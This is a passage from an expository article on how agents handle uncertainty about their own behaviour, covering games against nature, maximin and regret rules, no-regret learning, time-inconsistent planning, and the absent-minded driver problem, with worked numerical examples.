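# An agent's own behaviour as a source of uncertainty in decision theory and in games against nature

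## How an agent's own behaviour becomes something it must predict

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will result. In most textbook problems, the agent is uncertain about the outside world, such as which horse is fastest, whether it will rain, or how many black balls an urn holds. Decision theorists call this source of uncertainty "nature". When they treat it as a second player who picks the state of the world, they call the problem a game against nature. Game theory deals with other people, who choose for their own reasons and form expectations about one another.

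In both fields, an agent can also be uncertain about its own behaviour. Someone who signs up for a three-year degree needs some idea of whether she will still be studying in the third year. Whether someone gets a bank loan depends on what the bank expects him to do with the money. In such cases the right choice depends partly on the agent's own conduct, which the agent cannot simply look up because it is still partly up to the agent.

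### The exchange between agent and environment

In the standard model, the agent takes an action $a_t$ at each step $t$, and the environment, which is whatever receives the action, returns an observation $o_t$ and a payoff $r_t$. The history $h_t$ is the whole sequence up to that point. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every history, an action or a probability for each action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use this setting for idealised learning agents because it lets the environment respond to anything in the history. The one remaining restriction is that later actions cannot affect earlier observations, which *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists as the chronological condition.

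Write $\mu(o_t, r_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$ for the probability that environment $\mu$ returns a given observation and payoff after a given history and action. If the exchange lasts $m$ steps, a complete history $h_m$ has the probability

$$P^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_m)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}\pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\;\mu(o_t,r_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t),$$

and the expected payoff of the policy is the average of the total payoff over all histories:

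$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}=\sum_{h_m}P^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_m)\,(r_1+\dots+r_m).$$

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, fix the number of steps. Wyeth and Hutter let the exchange run forever and weight the payoffs so that the total stays finite. In both versions, $\pi$ is the only factor in the product that describes how the agent behaves. The factor $\mu$ depends on the actions the agent has taken, but not on the rule it used to choose them.

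The value of an early action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. A small decision tree from van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, shows this. An agent can take a sure payoff of 40 or toss a coin. Heads gives 100. After tails the agent chooses again, between 0 and 100. Tossing the coin is worth 100 to an agent that will take the 100 after tails, and $\tfrac12\cdot 100+\tfrac12\cdot 0=50$ to an agent that will take the 0. Van Hees and Roy assume an ideal agent that never makes a mistake, so they can calculate backwards from the last choice. The agent will take the 100 after tails, so tossing is worth 100 and the agent tosses.

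People are less sure of what they will do later. By the time the coin has landed, a person may be tired or tempted and may take the option that she now values at 0. Such conflicts between a plan and a later choice have had their own literature since the 1950s. Let $q$ be the probability that she will take the 100. Tossing is then worth $50+50q$. If the alternative is a sure payoff of 40, she doesn't need to know $q$, because tossing is worth at least 50. If the sure payoff is 70, she should toss only when $q$ exceeds 0.4, so she has to estimate how likely she is to take the 100.

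### Two rules for choosing under uncertainty

The agent usually does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent deals with this by holding one probability distribution. It gives every environment $\nu$ that it considers possible a weight $w(\nu)$, updates the weights by conditioning on the history, and chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff under those weights:

$$\pi_{\text{Bayes}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

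*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise defines its Bayesian agent as one that acts optimally in the weighted mixture of all the environments in its class.

The woman with the coin can use this rule if she treats her later self as part of the environment. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be steady, with $q=0.9$, or weak, with $q=0.2$. Her average $q$ is 0.55, which makes tossing worth 77.5, so she turns down the sure 70.

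She may feel, however, that she has no basis for calling the two equally likely. An agent in that position can work with a credal set, a closed and convex set $\mathcal{C}$ of probability distributions, none of which it ranks as more likely than another. ("Convex" means that the set also contains every mixture of its members.) The maximin rule tells such an agent to choose the policy whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest:

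$$\pi_{\text{maximin}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w\in\mathcal{C}}\,\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

When $\mathcal{C}$ has a single member, the two formulas coincide. If the woman allows every weighting of steady against weak, $q$ can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The lowest expected payoff of tossing is then 60, so she takes the 70. Her payoffs and the candidate values of $q$ are the same as before, but she now represents her doubt about herself differently.

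*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives the best-known foundation for the maximin rule. It starts from Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, while urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. People who can win 100 dollars by naming the colour of a ball do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability distribution fits this pattern, because black and red in urn B would each need a probability below one half, and the two must add up to one. Under the maximin rule, a set of distributions does fit. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of 30 dollars, against 50 for urn A.

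Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions behaves exactly as if it applied the maximin rule to some closed convex set of probability distributions. All but two of the conditions are conventional. The first exception, uncertainty aversion, requires an agent that is indifferent between two bets to like a mixture of them at least as much as either. The second weakens a classical axiom by requiring only that a preference between two bets survive when the agent mixes both with the same *certain* prize. A mixture with an uncertain prize might serve as a hedge, which could give the agent good reason to change its preference.

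The theorem leaves open where the set comes from. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, builds it from data. He counts how often each state has occurred in $n$ independent observations and admits every distribution within a distance

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed frequencies, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible states. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the set then contains the true distribution, and the agent's true expected payoff is no lower than the worst case it planned for. For two states, 100 observations and $\delta=0.05$, the set reaches about 15 percentage points to either side of the observed frequency. The guarantee needs observations from a distribution that stays put, and a person's record of her own past choices may not be of that sort. She can read the record and resolve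 to do better.

### Where the agent is uncertain about itself

An agent can be uncertain about the act it is now considering, the acts it will choose later, and its policy, which others try to anticipate. A single situation can involve all three kinds of uncertainty, but each needs different treatment.

Thoma's *Decision Theory* considers someone deciding whether to live on a boat and sail the Caribbean for a year, and lists what she does not know: whether she can make a living, whether the boat is seaworthy, whether she will miss her friends, and how bad the next winter will be at home. The list omits whether she will go, which she also does not know until she decides. Fernandes's *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* discusses accounts on which this uncertainty is essential to deliberation. On these accounts, a person's evidence while she deliberates does not determine what she will decide,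 so she appears free to decide either way. Everitt and colleagues need a similar uncertainty for a technical reason. Their agent's model of the world includes its own actions and must give every available action a positive probability, because the agent cannot condition on an action it has already ruled out. Whether it makes sense for an agent to have such probabilities at all has long been disputed.

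Later acts raise a different difficulty. In *Uncertainty and Control*, Hansson (2017) asks whether he can open a box of chocolates and take just one, and whether, if he joins his friends at the pub, he will come home early and sober enough to finish the work he has promised for the morning. By deciding now, he can settle whether he opens the box or goes to the pub, but he can only influence whether he later takes a second chocolate or a last drink.

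In the remaining case, other people predict the agent's behaviour. Employers try to predict whether an employee is trustworthy, and Everitt and colleagues mention spouses and parents who make similar predictions. An employer who expects theft will not hand over the keys to the shop, so the employee never gets the chance to steal or refrain. His policy, the rule for what he *would* do with the keys, has still affected his payoff. He may be unsure of that policy if he has never held anybody's keys, and he may be unsure what the employer thinks it is.

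Suppose a person replaces the coin in the example, and she prefers to send agents that take the 0 down the tails branch. She does so with probability 0.9 if she expects the agent to take the 0, and with probability 0.1 if she expects it to take the 100. If her expectations are correct, the first option is still worth 100 to an agent that will take the 100, but its value to an agent that will take the 0 falls from 50 to 10. Van Hees and Roy remark that in decision theory, what an ideal agent would do if it strayed from its own plan usually has no consequence. That no longer holds once somebody responds to predictions of what the agent would do. In the notation above, $\mu(o_t,r_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t)$ then has to become $\mu(o_t,r_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t,\pi)$, because the environment is policy-dependent, meaning that it responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions.

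*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples involving artificial agents: human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style, and users who adapt to a recommendation system's known behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out that when the stakes are high enough, even a predictor only somewhat better than chance creates the problem.

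An agent that faces such a predictor also lacks the probability of each response to its actions, which it needs to calculate its expected payoff. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes how game theory uses the other party's payoffs instead. If these are exactly opposed to the agent's, and the other party moves after it, the agent's minimum payoff over the possible responses replaces the average. Few employers or drivers are that hostile, so the minimum is a cautious assumption about them.

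### Lack of knowledge and lack of decision

Hansson argues that the word "uncertain" covers two conditions that decision theorists seldom distinguish. A reader who is uncertain whether a book is a translation lacks knowledge, which Hansson calls epistemic uncertainty. If she is uncertain whether she will read the book, she has not made up her mind, or not firmly enough. This is agentive uncertainty, and it would be odd to describe it as a lack of knowledge. The distinction is relative to the agent. If a teacher has not decided what grade to give a student, her uncertainty about the grade is agentive and his is epistemic.

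An agent can reduce epistemic uncertainty by getting more information and remove agentive uncertainty by making a decision. An agent in full control of its future acts could therefore treat a series of choices as one, by making a plan and following it. An agent without such control should assess the ways in which it may come to act, and Hansson allows it to use either probabilities or a maximin rule. He thinks the typical person does not know whether she has such control, and so does not know whether her uncertainty is epistemic or agentive.

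His main example is a woman who has decided to go to the gym twice a week and wonders whether to buy a twelve-month card. The card is cheaper than paying at each visit if she keeps to her plan, and a waste of money if she does not. She has read that most beginners give up, and if she were advising a stranger, that would be enough reason to advise against the card. But buying the card may also help her to persuade herself to go. In the terms of the coin example, buying it may change $q$, so the failure rate among all beginners is not obviously the right figure for her.

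Hansson thinks neither attitude is always sensible. A secret agent who volunteers for a dangerous mission because she has resolved never to talk under torture should have treated her endurance as uncertain. Another character, who tells herself over drinks that she cannot control herself in such situations and that it is meaningless to try, should have treated her fidelity as something to decide. An outsider can switch between the two attitudes. Hansson observes that doctors encourage a smoker by telling him that quitting is within his power, and then, if he fails, point to the circumstances that made it hard. It is much harder to manage one's own beliefs this way, and Hansson ends by suggesting that a mild illusion of control may serve people better than any rule. He invented his cases and chose them so that most readers would agree about them, and he offers no test of how much control an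 agent has. The cases do show that the question arises well outside philosophers' puzzles.

### Acts and states

The framework that Leonard Savage published in 1954, which much of decision theory still uses, has no place for an agent's predictions of its own later conduct. Savage divides a decision problem into acts, states and consequences. A state is a description of the world complete enough to fix what every act would lead to, and an act is a function from states to consequences, as Levi (2012) reports by way of Peter Hammond in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*. The agent assigns probabilities to the states and chooses freely among the acts. If it counts its later conduct among the states, it can forecast that conduct but not decide it. If it counts that conduct among the acts, every option becomes a complete plan that it chooses once and carries out without fail, so the problem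 leaves out the possibility that it will not keep to the plan. Savage held that his theory was strictly valid only in what he called small worlds, where, as *Making decisions in large worlds* explains, it is always feasible to look before you leap. Other people's predictions of the agent raise a different problem. Such a prediction belongs to the state, yet the probability that the agent should give it may vary with the act under consideration. Simeone avoids this by assuming that the agent cannot modify the distribution of states. Everitt and colleagues drop that separation and find that Savage's rule no longer yields an answer, because it needs a probability for each outcome given each act, and one can calculate that probability either by treating the act as evidence about the prediction or by leaving the probability of the prediction unchanged.

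## Nature as an opponent, 1928 to 1957

An agent that wants to maximise its expected payoff needs a probability for each state of the world, and it often has no good basis for one. Game theory offered a way to choose without these probabilities. In a game between two people with exactly opposed interests, a player can use the maximin rule without knowing how likely each of her opponent's moves is. In the 1940s and early 1950s, statisticians and economists applied the same reasoning to problems in which the weather or an unknown quantity takes the place of the opponent. The agent then needs a table of payoffs but not a prior, which is the probability distribution a Bayesian agent holds before it sees any data.

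### The minimax theorem

Dantzig (1956), in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem*, credits John von Neumann with laying the foundations of the theory between 1928 and 1941. The minimax theorem of 1928 concerns zero-sum games, in which one player wins what the other loses. Let $u_{ij}$ be the first player's payoff when she takes action $i$ and her opponent takes action $j$. Each player has finitely many actions and may either pick one outright, which is a pure strategy, or draw one by lot with fixed probabilities, which is a mixed strategy. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' mixed strategies, then

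$$\max_x\min_y\sum_{i,j}x_i\,u_{ij}\,y_j=\min_y\max_x\sum_{i,j}x_i\,u_{ij}\,y_j=v.$$

On the left, the first player commits to $x$ and the opponent replies, while on the right the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player loses nothing by announcing her probabilities in advance, as long as she keeps the result of the draw secret. The number $v$ is the value of the game.

Take a farmer who has to choose between two crops before she knows the weather:

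| | Dry year | Wet year |
|---|---|---|
| Sorghum | 100 | 20 |
| Rice | 40 | 60 |

If she must choose one crop and nature then picks the worst weather for it, she gets 20 from sorghum and 40 from rice, so she chooses rice. If nature had to choose first, she could be sure of at least 60. Now let her plant sorghum with probability $p$. Her expected payoff is $40+60p$ in a dry year and $60-40p$ in a wet one. The two are equal at $p=0.2$, where she expects 52 whatever the weather, and any other $p$ lowers one of them below 52. If nature makes a dry year 40 per cent likely, both crops have an expected payoff of 52, so she cannot do better and the value of the game is 52.

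Against a human opponent, the extra 12 comes from hiding the choice of crop. *Statistical Games* (Konczer, 2024) gives a formula for this effect in a game where both players pick one of three items and the first player loses if the picks match. An opponent who has learned the first player's probabilities $\sigma$ will always pick her most frequent item, so her worst-case chance of winning is $1-\max(\sigma)$. This chance ranges from zero if she always picks the same item to two thirds if she picks each equally often.

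The mixture works as a hedge for the farmer, who has no need to hide her choice from the weather. She could get the same 52 without drawing lots by sowing a fifth of her land with sorghum. If her field is too small to divide, she has to draw lots, and she may then have reason not to follow the result. Once the lot has fallen on sorghum, her worst case is 20, and applying the same rule again would lead her to plant rice instead.

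### Wald's statistical decisions

Abraham Wald pointed out in 1939 that testing a hypothesis and estimating a quantity are both special cases of a single decision problem. A statistician sees some data and chooses an action, and her loss depends on the action and on a state she does not know. Over the next decade Wald developed this into a zero-sum game. Nature chooses the state, and the statistician chooses a rule that assigns an action to every possible set of data. Wald's minimax rule is the one whose expected loss in its worst state is lowest.

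Konczer, who names Wald and Savage among his forerunners, solves a very small game of this kind. In scenario A, a hidden pair of digits is 00. In scenario B, it is 01 or 10. The statistician may look at one digit and must then guess the scenario. A 1 means the scenario is B. A statistician who always guesses A after a 0 is right only half the time under B. In Konczer's solution, she chooses the digit at random and, after a 0, guesses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. She is then right with probability 2/3 under A, and with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ under B.

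Nature's best strategy is to choose A with probability 1/3. This gives the statistician a prior derived from the rules of the game instead of from her opinions, called the least favourable prior. Under this prior, Bayes's rule makes A and B equally likely after a 0, so a Bayesian agent would be content to guess A every time. The prior gives the right value for the game, but it does not by itself lead the agent to randomise, and an agent that does not randomise loses the guarantee.

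### Savage's regret and Milnor's conditions

Judging an act only by its lowest payoff can seem too pessimistic. In 1951 Savage proposed choosing the act whose largest regret is smallest. An act's regret in a given state is the payoff of the best act in that state minus the act's own payoff. In the farmer's table, sorghum has a regret of 0 in a dry year and 40 in a wet one, and rice has regrets of 60 and 0. If she has to plant a single crop, she chooses sorghum under minimax regret and rice under maximin. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend Savage's rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

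Leonid Hurwicz suggested another compromise in the same year. The agent gives weight $\alpha$ to an act's best payoff and $1-\alpha$ to its worst, so the farmer should plant sorghum if $\alpha$ is above one third. A much older rule, usually credited to Laplace, treats all states as equally likely, which gives sorghum a value of 60 and rice a value of 50.

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by the general conditions they satisfy. Hurwicz had already characterised his own rule in this way, using axioms for which he cited Herman Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The farmer's table shows why no rule satisfied all of Milnor's conditions.

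Suppose the government starts paying every farmer 30 in a wet year. A farmer gets the money whatever she plants, so it should not affect her choice. But sorghum now yields 100 in a dry year and 50 in a wet one, while rice yields 40 and 90. Sorghum's worst payoff is 50 and rice's is 40, so the maximin choice switches from rice to sorghum. The minimax regret choice stays the same, because regret is the best payoff for that year's weather minus the payoff received, and the payment adds 30 to both.

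Minimax regret has a different weakness. If the farmer also considers taro, which pays 10 in a dry year and 100 in a wet one, the wet-year regret of sorghum rises to 80. The largest regret of rice stays at 60, and that of taro is 90. The rule now picks rice over sorghum, although the only change is the addition of a crop she does not plant. Equal weighting fails when the states are described more finely. If she splits "wet" into wet years with an odd and an even number of rainy days, each of the three states gets a weight of one third. The average payoff of sorghum falls to about 47 and that of rice rises to about 53, so she switches from sorghum to rice.

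Milnor showed that no rule can satisfy all of his conditions. Equal weighting of the states is the only rule under which the names of the states make no difference, an act that is better in every state ranks higher, and neither a payment like the government's nor an extra crop changes the ranking of the existing acts. But splitting one state into two can change that rule's ranking, which another of his conditions forbids.

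### Repeated play

An agent that meets the same problem many times can learn from nature's past moves. If it took actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and nature made the moves $y_1,\dots,y_T$, its regret is

$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,y_t),$$

the payoff of the best fixed action, with nature's moves held as they were, minus the payoff obtained. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, stress that this definition needs no assumption about where the moves come from.

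*Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) gives a short sequence on which an agent does badly if it always takes the action that has done best so far. Suppose that an agent follows one of two forecasters each day and incurs a loss for that forecaster's errors. On the first day the two forecasters' losses are 0 and 0.5. After that, they are 1 and 0 on one day, 0 and 1 on the next, and so on in alternation. The last column below shows a randomising rule, which every day adds a new random number between 0 and 5 to each forecaster's total loss and follows the forecaster with the lower sum.

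| Day | Cost of forecaster 1 | Cost of forecaster 2 | Totals before the day | Cost of following the leader | Expected cost of the randomising rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.595 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1.5 | 1 | 0.595 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 and 1.5 | 1 | 0.595 |

The leader is always the forecaster who is about to be wrong. Over 50 days, an agent that follows the leader has a total loss of 49, while the better forecaster has a total loss of 24.5. The randomising rule has a total loss of about 29.4, so its average regret is 0.1 a day. Over 5,000 days, with random numbers between 0 and 50, its average regret is about 0.01 a day. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a suitable range, the expected regret over $T$ days in a problem like this one is at most $2\sqrt{2T}$ on any sequence, so the average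 shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

The idea goes back to James Hannan, who published it in 1957. He told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, that as an army weather forecaster in the war he sometimes forecast by looking up past days with similar conditions. His rule adds random numbers to the counts of the opponent's past moves and plays the best reply to the result. Chen (1997), in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game*, reports his bound on the expected regret over $T$ plays as $\sqrt{6mT}\,B$, where $m$ is the number of moves open to the opponent and $B$ is the most that the agent's choice can matter on one play. With two moves and $B=1$, the average expected regret is at most 0.1 after 1,200 plays.

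Blackwell reached the same result by a different method in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). Each play of his games yields a payoff made up of several numbers. Katz, in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, describes the question as whether a player can force the average payoff to approach a chosen set. Blackwell proved that for a closed convex set she can do so exactly when, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, she has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set. She can do this without knowing which strategy the opponent will use.

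To apply this to regret, let the numbers be the agent's regrets for not having played each action, and let the set contain every list with no positive entry. An agent that knew the opponent's mixed strategy could play a best reply and have no positive expected regret, so the condition holds. The agent can get there by choosing each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret so far. Writing $R^+(a)$ for that regret and $p(a)$ for the probability, we have, for every move $y$,

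$$\sum_a R^+(a)\Big[u(a,y)-\sum_b p(b)\,u(b,y)\Big]=0.$$

So on average, the next play does not push the list of regrets further in the direction it already points. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are $n$ actions, the list's expected squared length grows by at most $n$ per play, so the expected regret after $T$ plays is at most $\sqrt{nT}$.

An agent needs some randomness because, as Fudenberg and Levine (1995) observe in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, an opponent who can predict a deterministic rule can always choose the move that hurts the agent most. They also call low regret a fairly weak standard. If a coin alternates between heads and tails, an agent that guesses right half the time has no regret, although anyone who noticed the pattern could guess right every time.

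### Why plan for the worst case

Nature has no interests and gains nothing from a farmer's loss. *Games and Decisions* (1957) records that social scientists objected less to the mathematics of game theory than to its application to empirical problems, and planning for the worst case is easy to criticise on those grounds. If seven years in ten are dry, sorghum is worth 76 on average, and a farmer who guards against a hostile nature by sticking to her mixture gives up 24 a year.

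The reply is that 52 is a guarantee, not a forecast. The farmer does not have to believe that nature is hostile, only that she does not know how often it will be dry. If she does know something, she can shrink the credal set. For example, if she is sure that the chance of a dry year is at least one half, sorghum has an expected payoff of at least 60, and the maximin choice is to plant only sorghum. The guarantee covers only the expected payoff, so a farmer who draws lots can still end up with sorghum in a wet year and collect 20, which is less than rice would have paid.

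A farmer who makes the same choice every year gives up less by guarding against the worst case. If a fraction $q$ of the years turns out dry and she has almost no average regret, she averages nearly the larger of $20+80q$ and $60-20q$ a year. That is 76 when $q$ is 0.7 and never less than 52, so in the long run she gets the guarantee and also benefits from favourable weather. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use such bounds to prove the minimax theorem itself. But the farmer may not farm long enough for her average regret to become small, because over forty harvests the bound of $\sqrt{nT}$ still allows about 18 a year on this table.

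### An imagined adversary

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, found a worst case inside a theory that does not mention one. The theory describes an agent with limited resources for deliberation. It starts from a default policy $p_0$ and pays for moving away from it, so that it maximises

$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x)-\frac1\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

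where $U(x)$ is the payoff of option $x$ and a larger $\beta$ makes deliberation cheaper. The best policy gives each option a probability proportional to $p_0(x)e^{\beta U(x)}$. Ortega and Lee prove that the same policy solves

$$\max_p\,\min_C\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[U-C\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\beta C}\big]\Big\}.$$

$\mathbb{E}_{p}$ is the average under the agent's policy and $\mathbb{E}_{p_0}$ is the average under the default. After the agent has chosen its policy, an adversary subtracts an amount $C(x)$ from the value of each option $x$ and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with $C(x)$. At the solution, the amounts subtracted make all options equally good.

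Suppose that the options are worth 60 and 50, the default is an even chance of each, and $\beta=0.1$. The agent takes the better option with probability 0.73, and the adversary subtracts exactly 10 more from that option's value than from the other's. On this reading, an agent that randomises because it cannot think any longer behaves as if it were protecting itself against someone who exploits predictable choices. The result shows only that the two calculations are equivalent, not that a bounded agent has an opponent in mind. Ortega and Lee remark that one can construct an objective to fit any policy.

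### What nature may not respond to

Their adversary sets its costs in response to the agent's policy, but it exists only in the calculation. The results on games against nature let nature move in almost any way, but they assume that its move cannot depend on the draw the agent is about to make. If it could, the farmer's guarantee would fall from 52 back to 40. Regret involves a stronger assumption, because it holds all of nature's moves fixed while it varies the agent's actions. The bounds still hold if an opponent reacts to earlier plays, but the comparison no longer shows how the agent would have done with other actions, since the opponent would have moved differently. Fudenberg and Levine mention an agent that always defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and has no regret, even against an opponent who would have cooperated if the agent had. Rain does not depend on what a farmer is disposed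 to plant, but an employer deciding whether to hand over the keys to the shop responds to what she expects the employee to do with them.

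## Planning around one's own later choices, 1955 to 1997

A person carrying out their own plan has preferences, unlike the weather, and those preferences may have changed since they made the plan. In the 1950s economists began to treat this as a problem with two parties, the agent now and the same agent later.

### Plans that do not last

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers someone who has a fixed stock to consume over some period and picks the plan that looks best today. He concludes that she will generally not keep to the plan if she is free to reconsider it, even if her means and desires turn out as she foresaw.

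The trouble comes from the way she discounts, that is, gives less weight to later satisfactions. Strotz separates two things on which the weight can depend. He may care about drinking champagne next 26 September because that is his birthday, and this reason is as strong in August as in January. He may also care less about it because it is still months away, and then the weight changes as the day approaches. Write $\lambda(d)$ for the weight of a satisfaction that is $d$ weeks away and $u(c)$ for the satisfaction from consuming $c$. In week $\tau$ the agent divides what she has left so as to maximise

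$$\sum_{t\ge\tau}\lambda(t-\tau)\,u(c_t).$$

At the best division, $\lambda(t-\tau)\,u'(c_t)$ is the same for every remaining week, since otherwise she could gain by moving a little consumption from one week to another.

Strotz works in continuous time, but three weeks are enough to show the effect. Suppose a student has 120 euros, gives the current week a weight of 1 and each later week a weight of ½, and gets satisfaction equal to the logarithm of what she spends. Her best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, so she spends 60 in the first week and plans to spend 30 in each of the others. When the second week arrives, it has a weight of 1 and the third still has ½, so she spends 40 of the remaining 60 instead of the planned 30 and leaves 20 for the third. She has learned nothing and discounts in the same way as before. Her choice changes because she now cares twice as much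 about the second week as about the third, whereas in the first week she cared about them equally.

This conflict cannot arise if the weights fall by the same proportion every week, so that $\lambda(d)=k^d$. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the second week counts for twice as much as the third, whether the agent is choosing in the first week or the second. Strotz proved that only weights of this form rule the conflict out in general. He supposed that most people are born with weights that favour the near future more heavily, and that parents and social pressure teach them to behave otherwise. Economists now call an agent dynamically consistent when its plan for a later situation matches its preference once it gets there. Shefrin (2025) counts both putting things off day after day and changing one's mind about planned risks as failures of dynamic consistency.

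A person who notices that she keeps abandoning her plans can respond in two ways. The first is to precommit, by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this lost him interest he could have used, and he attributed the popularity of savings clubs with poor returns to the same motive. The student might pay a small fee to have 30 euros locked away until the third week. Strotz thought that people would precommit more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are not, they also give something up to keep their options open.

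Her other option is what Strotz calls consistent planning, in which she rejects every plan she will not follow through and picks the best of the rest. To do this, she has to predict her later choices as she would predict someone else's, and Strotz writes that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compares her to a family of brothers in which the oldest always divides the yearly income from an estate. The oldest dies each year, and the next oldest has different favourites. The brother in charge can set up a trust that nobody can revoke, or give his favourites extra while he still has the power.

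Predicting one's own later choices changes the first step in some problems, but not in the student's. If she knows that she will split whatever remains two to one, it is still best for her to spend 60 euros in the first week, and only the locked box would help her.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A woman has work to finish in the morning and an invitation to the pub that evening. At ten o'clock that night, she judges the possible evenings differently than she did in the afternoon.

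| | Value in the afternoon | Value at ten o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 50 | 30 |
| Go and leave at ten | 80 | 40 |
| Go and stay until closing time | 20 | 60 |

A naive agent picks the plan that now looks best without asking whether she will keep to it. She goes to the pub meaning to leave at ten, reconsiders at ten, and stays, which is worth 20 by her afternoon standard. Sophisticated choice is planning that predicts one's later choices and takes them as given. A sophisticated agent works out that at ten she will value staying at 60 and leaving at 40, so going to the pub means staying until closing time. She stays at home and gets 50. If a friend offers to drag her out at ten for a fee worth 10, she accepts, goes to the pub, and gets 70.

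Peter Hammond compared these two kinds of agent in 1976, using the example of someone tempted to try an addictive drug. Edward McClennen defended a third kind, the resolute agent, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent adopts the plan worth 80 and carries it out because it was her plan, although at ten o'clock she would otherwise have preferred to stay.

The resolute agent does best by her afternoon values, and she avoids the friend's fee. At ten o'clock, she also prefers an evening that ends at ten (40) to an evening at home (30), so she prefers the resolute agent's evening to the sophisticated agent's at both times. The argument for resoluteness therefore does not depend on favouring her afternoon values over her later ones. McClennen regarded the sophisticated agent's loss as a failure of cooperation between her earlier and later selves, much like that of two people who each pursue their own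 interests and both end up worse off.

The objection is that at ten she takes 40 when she could have 60. By then she can no longer choose to have stayed at home, and on the usual view of rational choice, only what an agent can still bring about should matter to her. Her resolution may have changed what she wants, so that leaving is now worth more than 60 to her. In that case the table is wrong and there was no conflict, because a naive agent with the same values would also have gone home. If her wants have not changed, she acts against them when she leaves. A defender can reply that she would never have had the evening if she were not the sort of person who leaves. But at ten she has already had that benefit and would keep it if she stayed.

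It is also unclear whether she can keep to her plan. In the afternoon, the naive agent and the resolute agent make the same plan and may be equally sincere about it. As in the coin example, the plan is worth trying only if the probability that she will keep to it is above ½ when the alternative is staying at home, or above 5/6 when the alternative is paying the friend. Someone who means to be resolute therefore still needs to forecast her own behaviour, unless making the resolution is enough to ensure that she keeps it. Nor should she keep to the plan whatever happens. If someone at the pub turns out to be in trouble, she may have good reason to stay. A sensible plan would allow for such cases, though at ten o'clock many poor reasons to stay can also look like good ones.

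Such conflicts can also arise for an agent with constant tastes if it applies the maximin rule to a credal set, and some theorists recommend sophisticated choice in this case as well. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn later proposed a rule for planning when the decision situation itself will change.

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can produce a conflict between plan and action even when the agent's preferences don't change. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man who sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second junction, which is worth 4 to him. The first junction leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The junctions look alike, and when he comes to one he will not remember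 whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in advance.

An agent with perfect recall remembers everything she has seen and done. If her tastes do not change, a plan that was best at the start remains best at every later step, so it makes no difference whether she decides everything beforehand or one step at a time. The driver lacks perfect recall, so the timing of the decisions can matter.

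Suppose first that the driver has to choose one action for both junctions. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. Under this plan he will see both junctions, so when he comes to one, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth $\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 4=2$, which is better than 1, so he wants to change his plan. But if he exits at every junction he reaches, he never gets past the first, so he must be at the first junction now and should continue.

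He can do better by letting a random device decide, with a new draw at each junction. If he continues with probability $p$, his expected payoff is

$$V(p)=p(1-p)\cdot 4+p^2\cdot 1=4p-3p^2.$$

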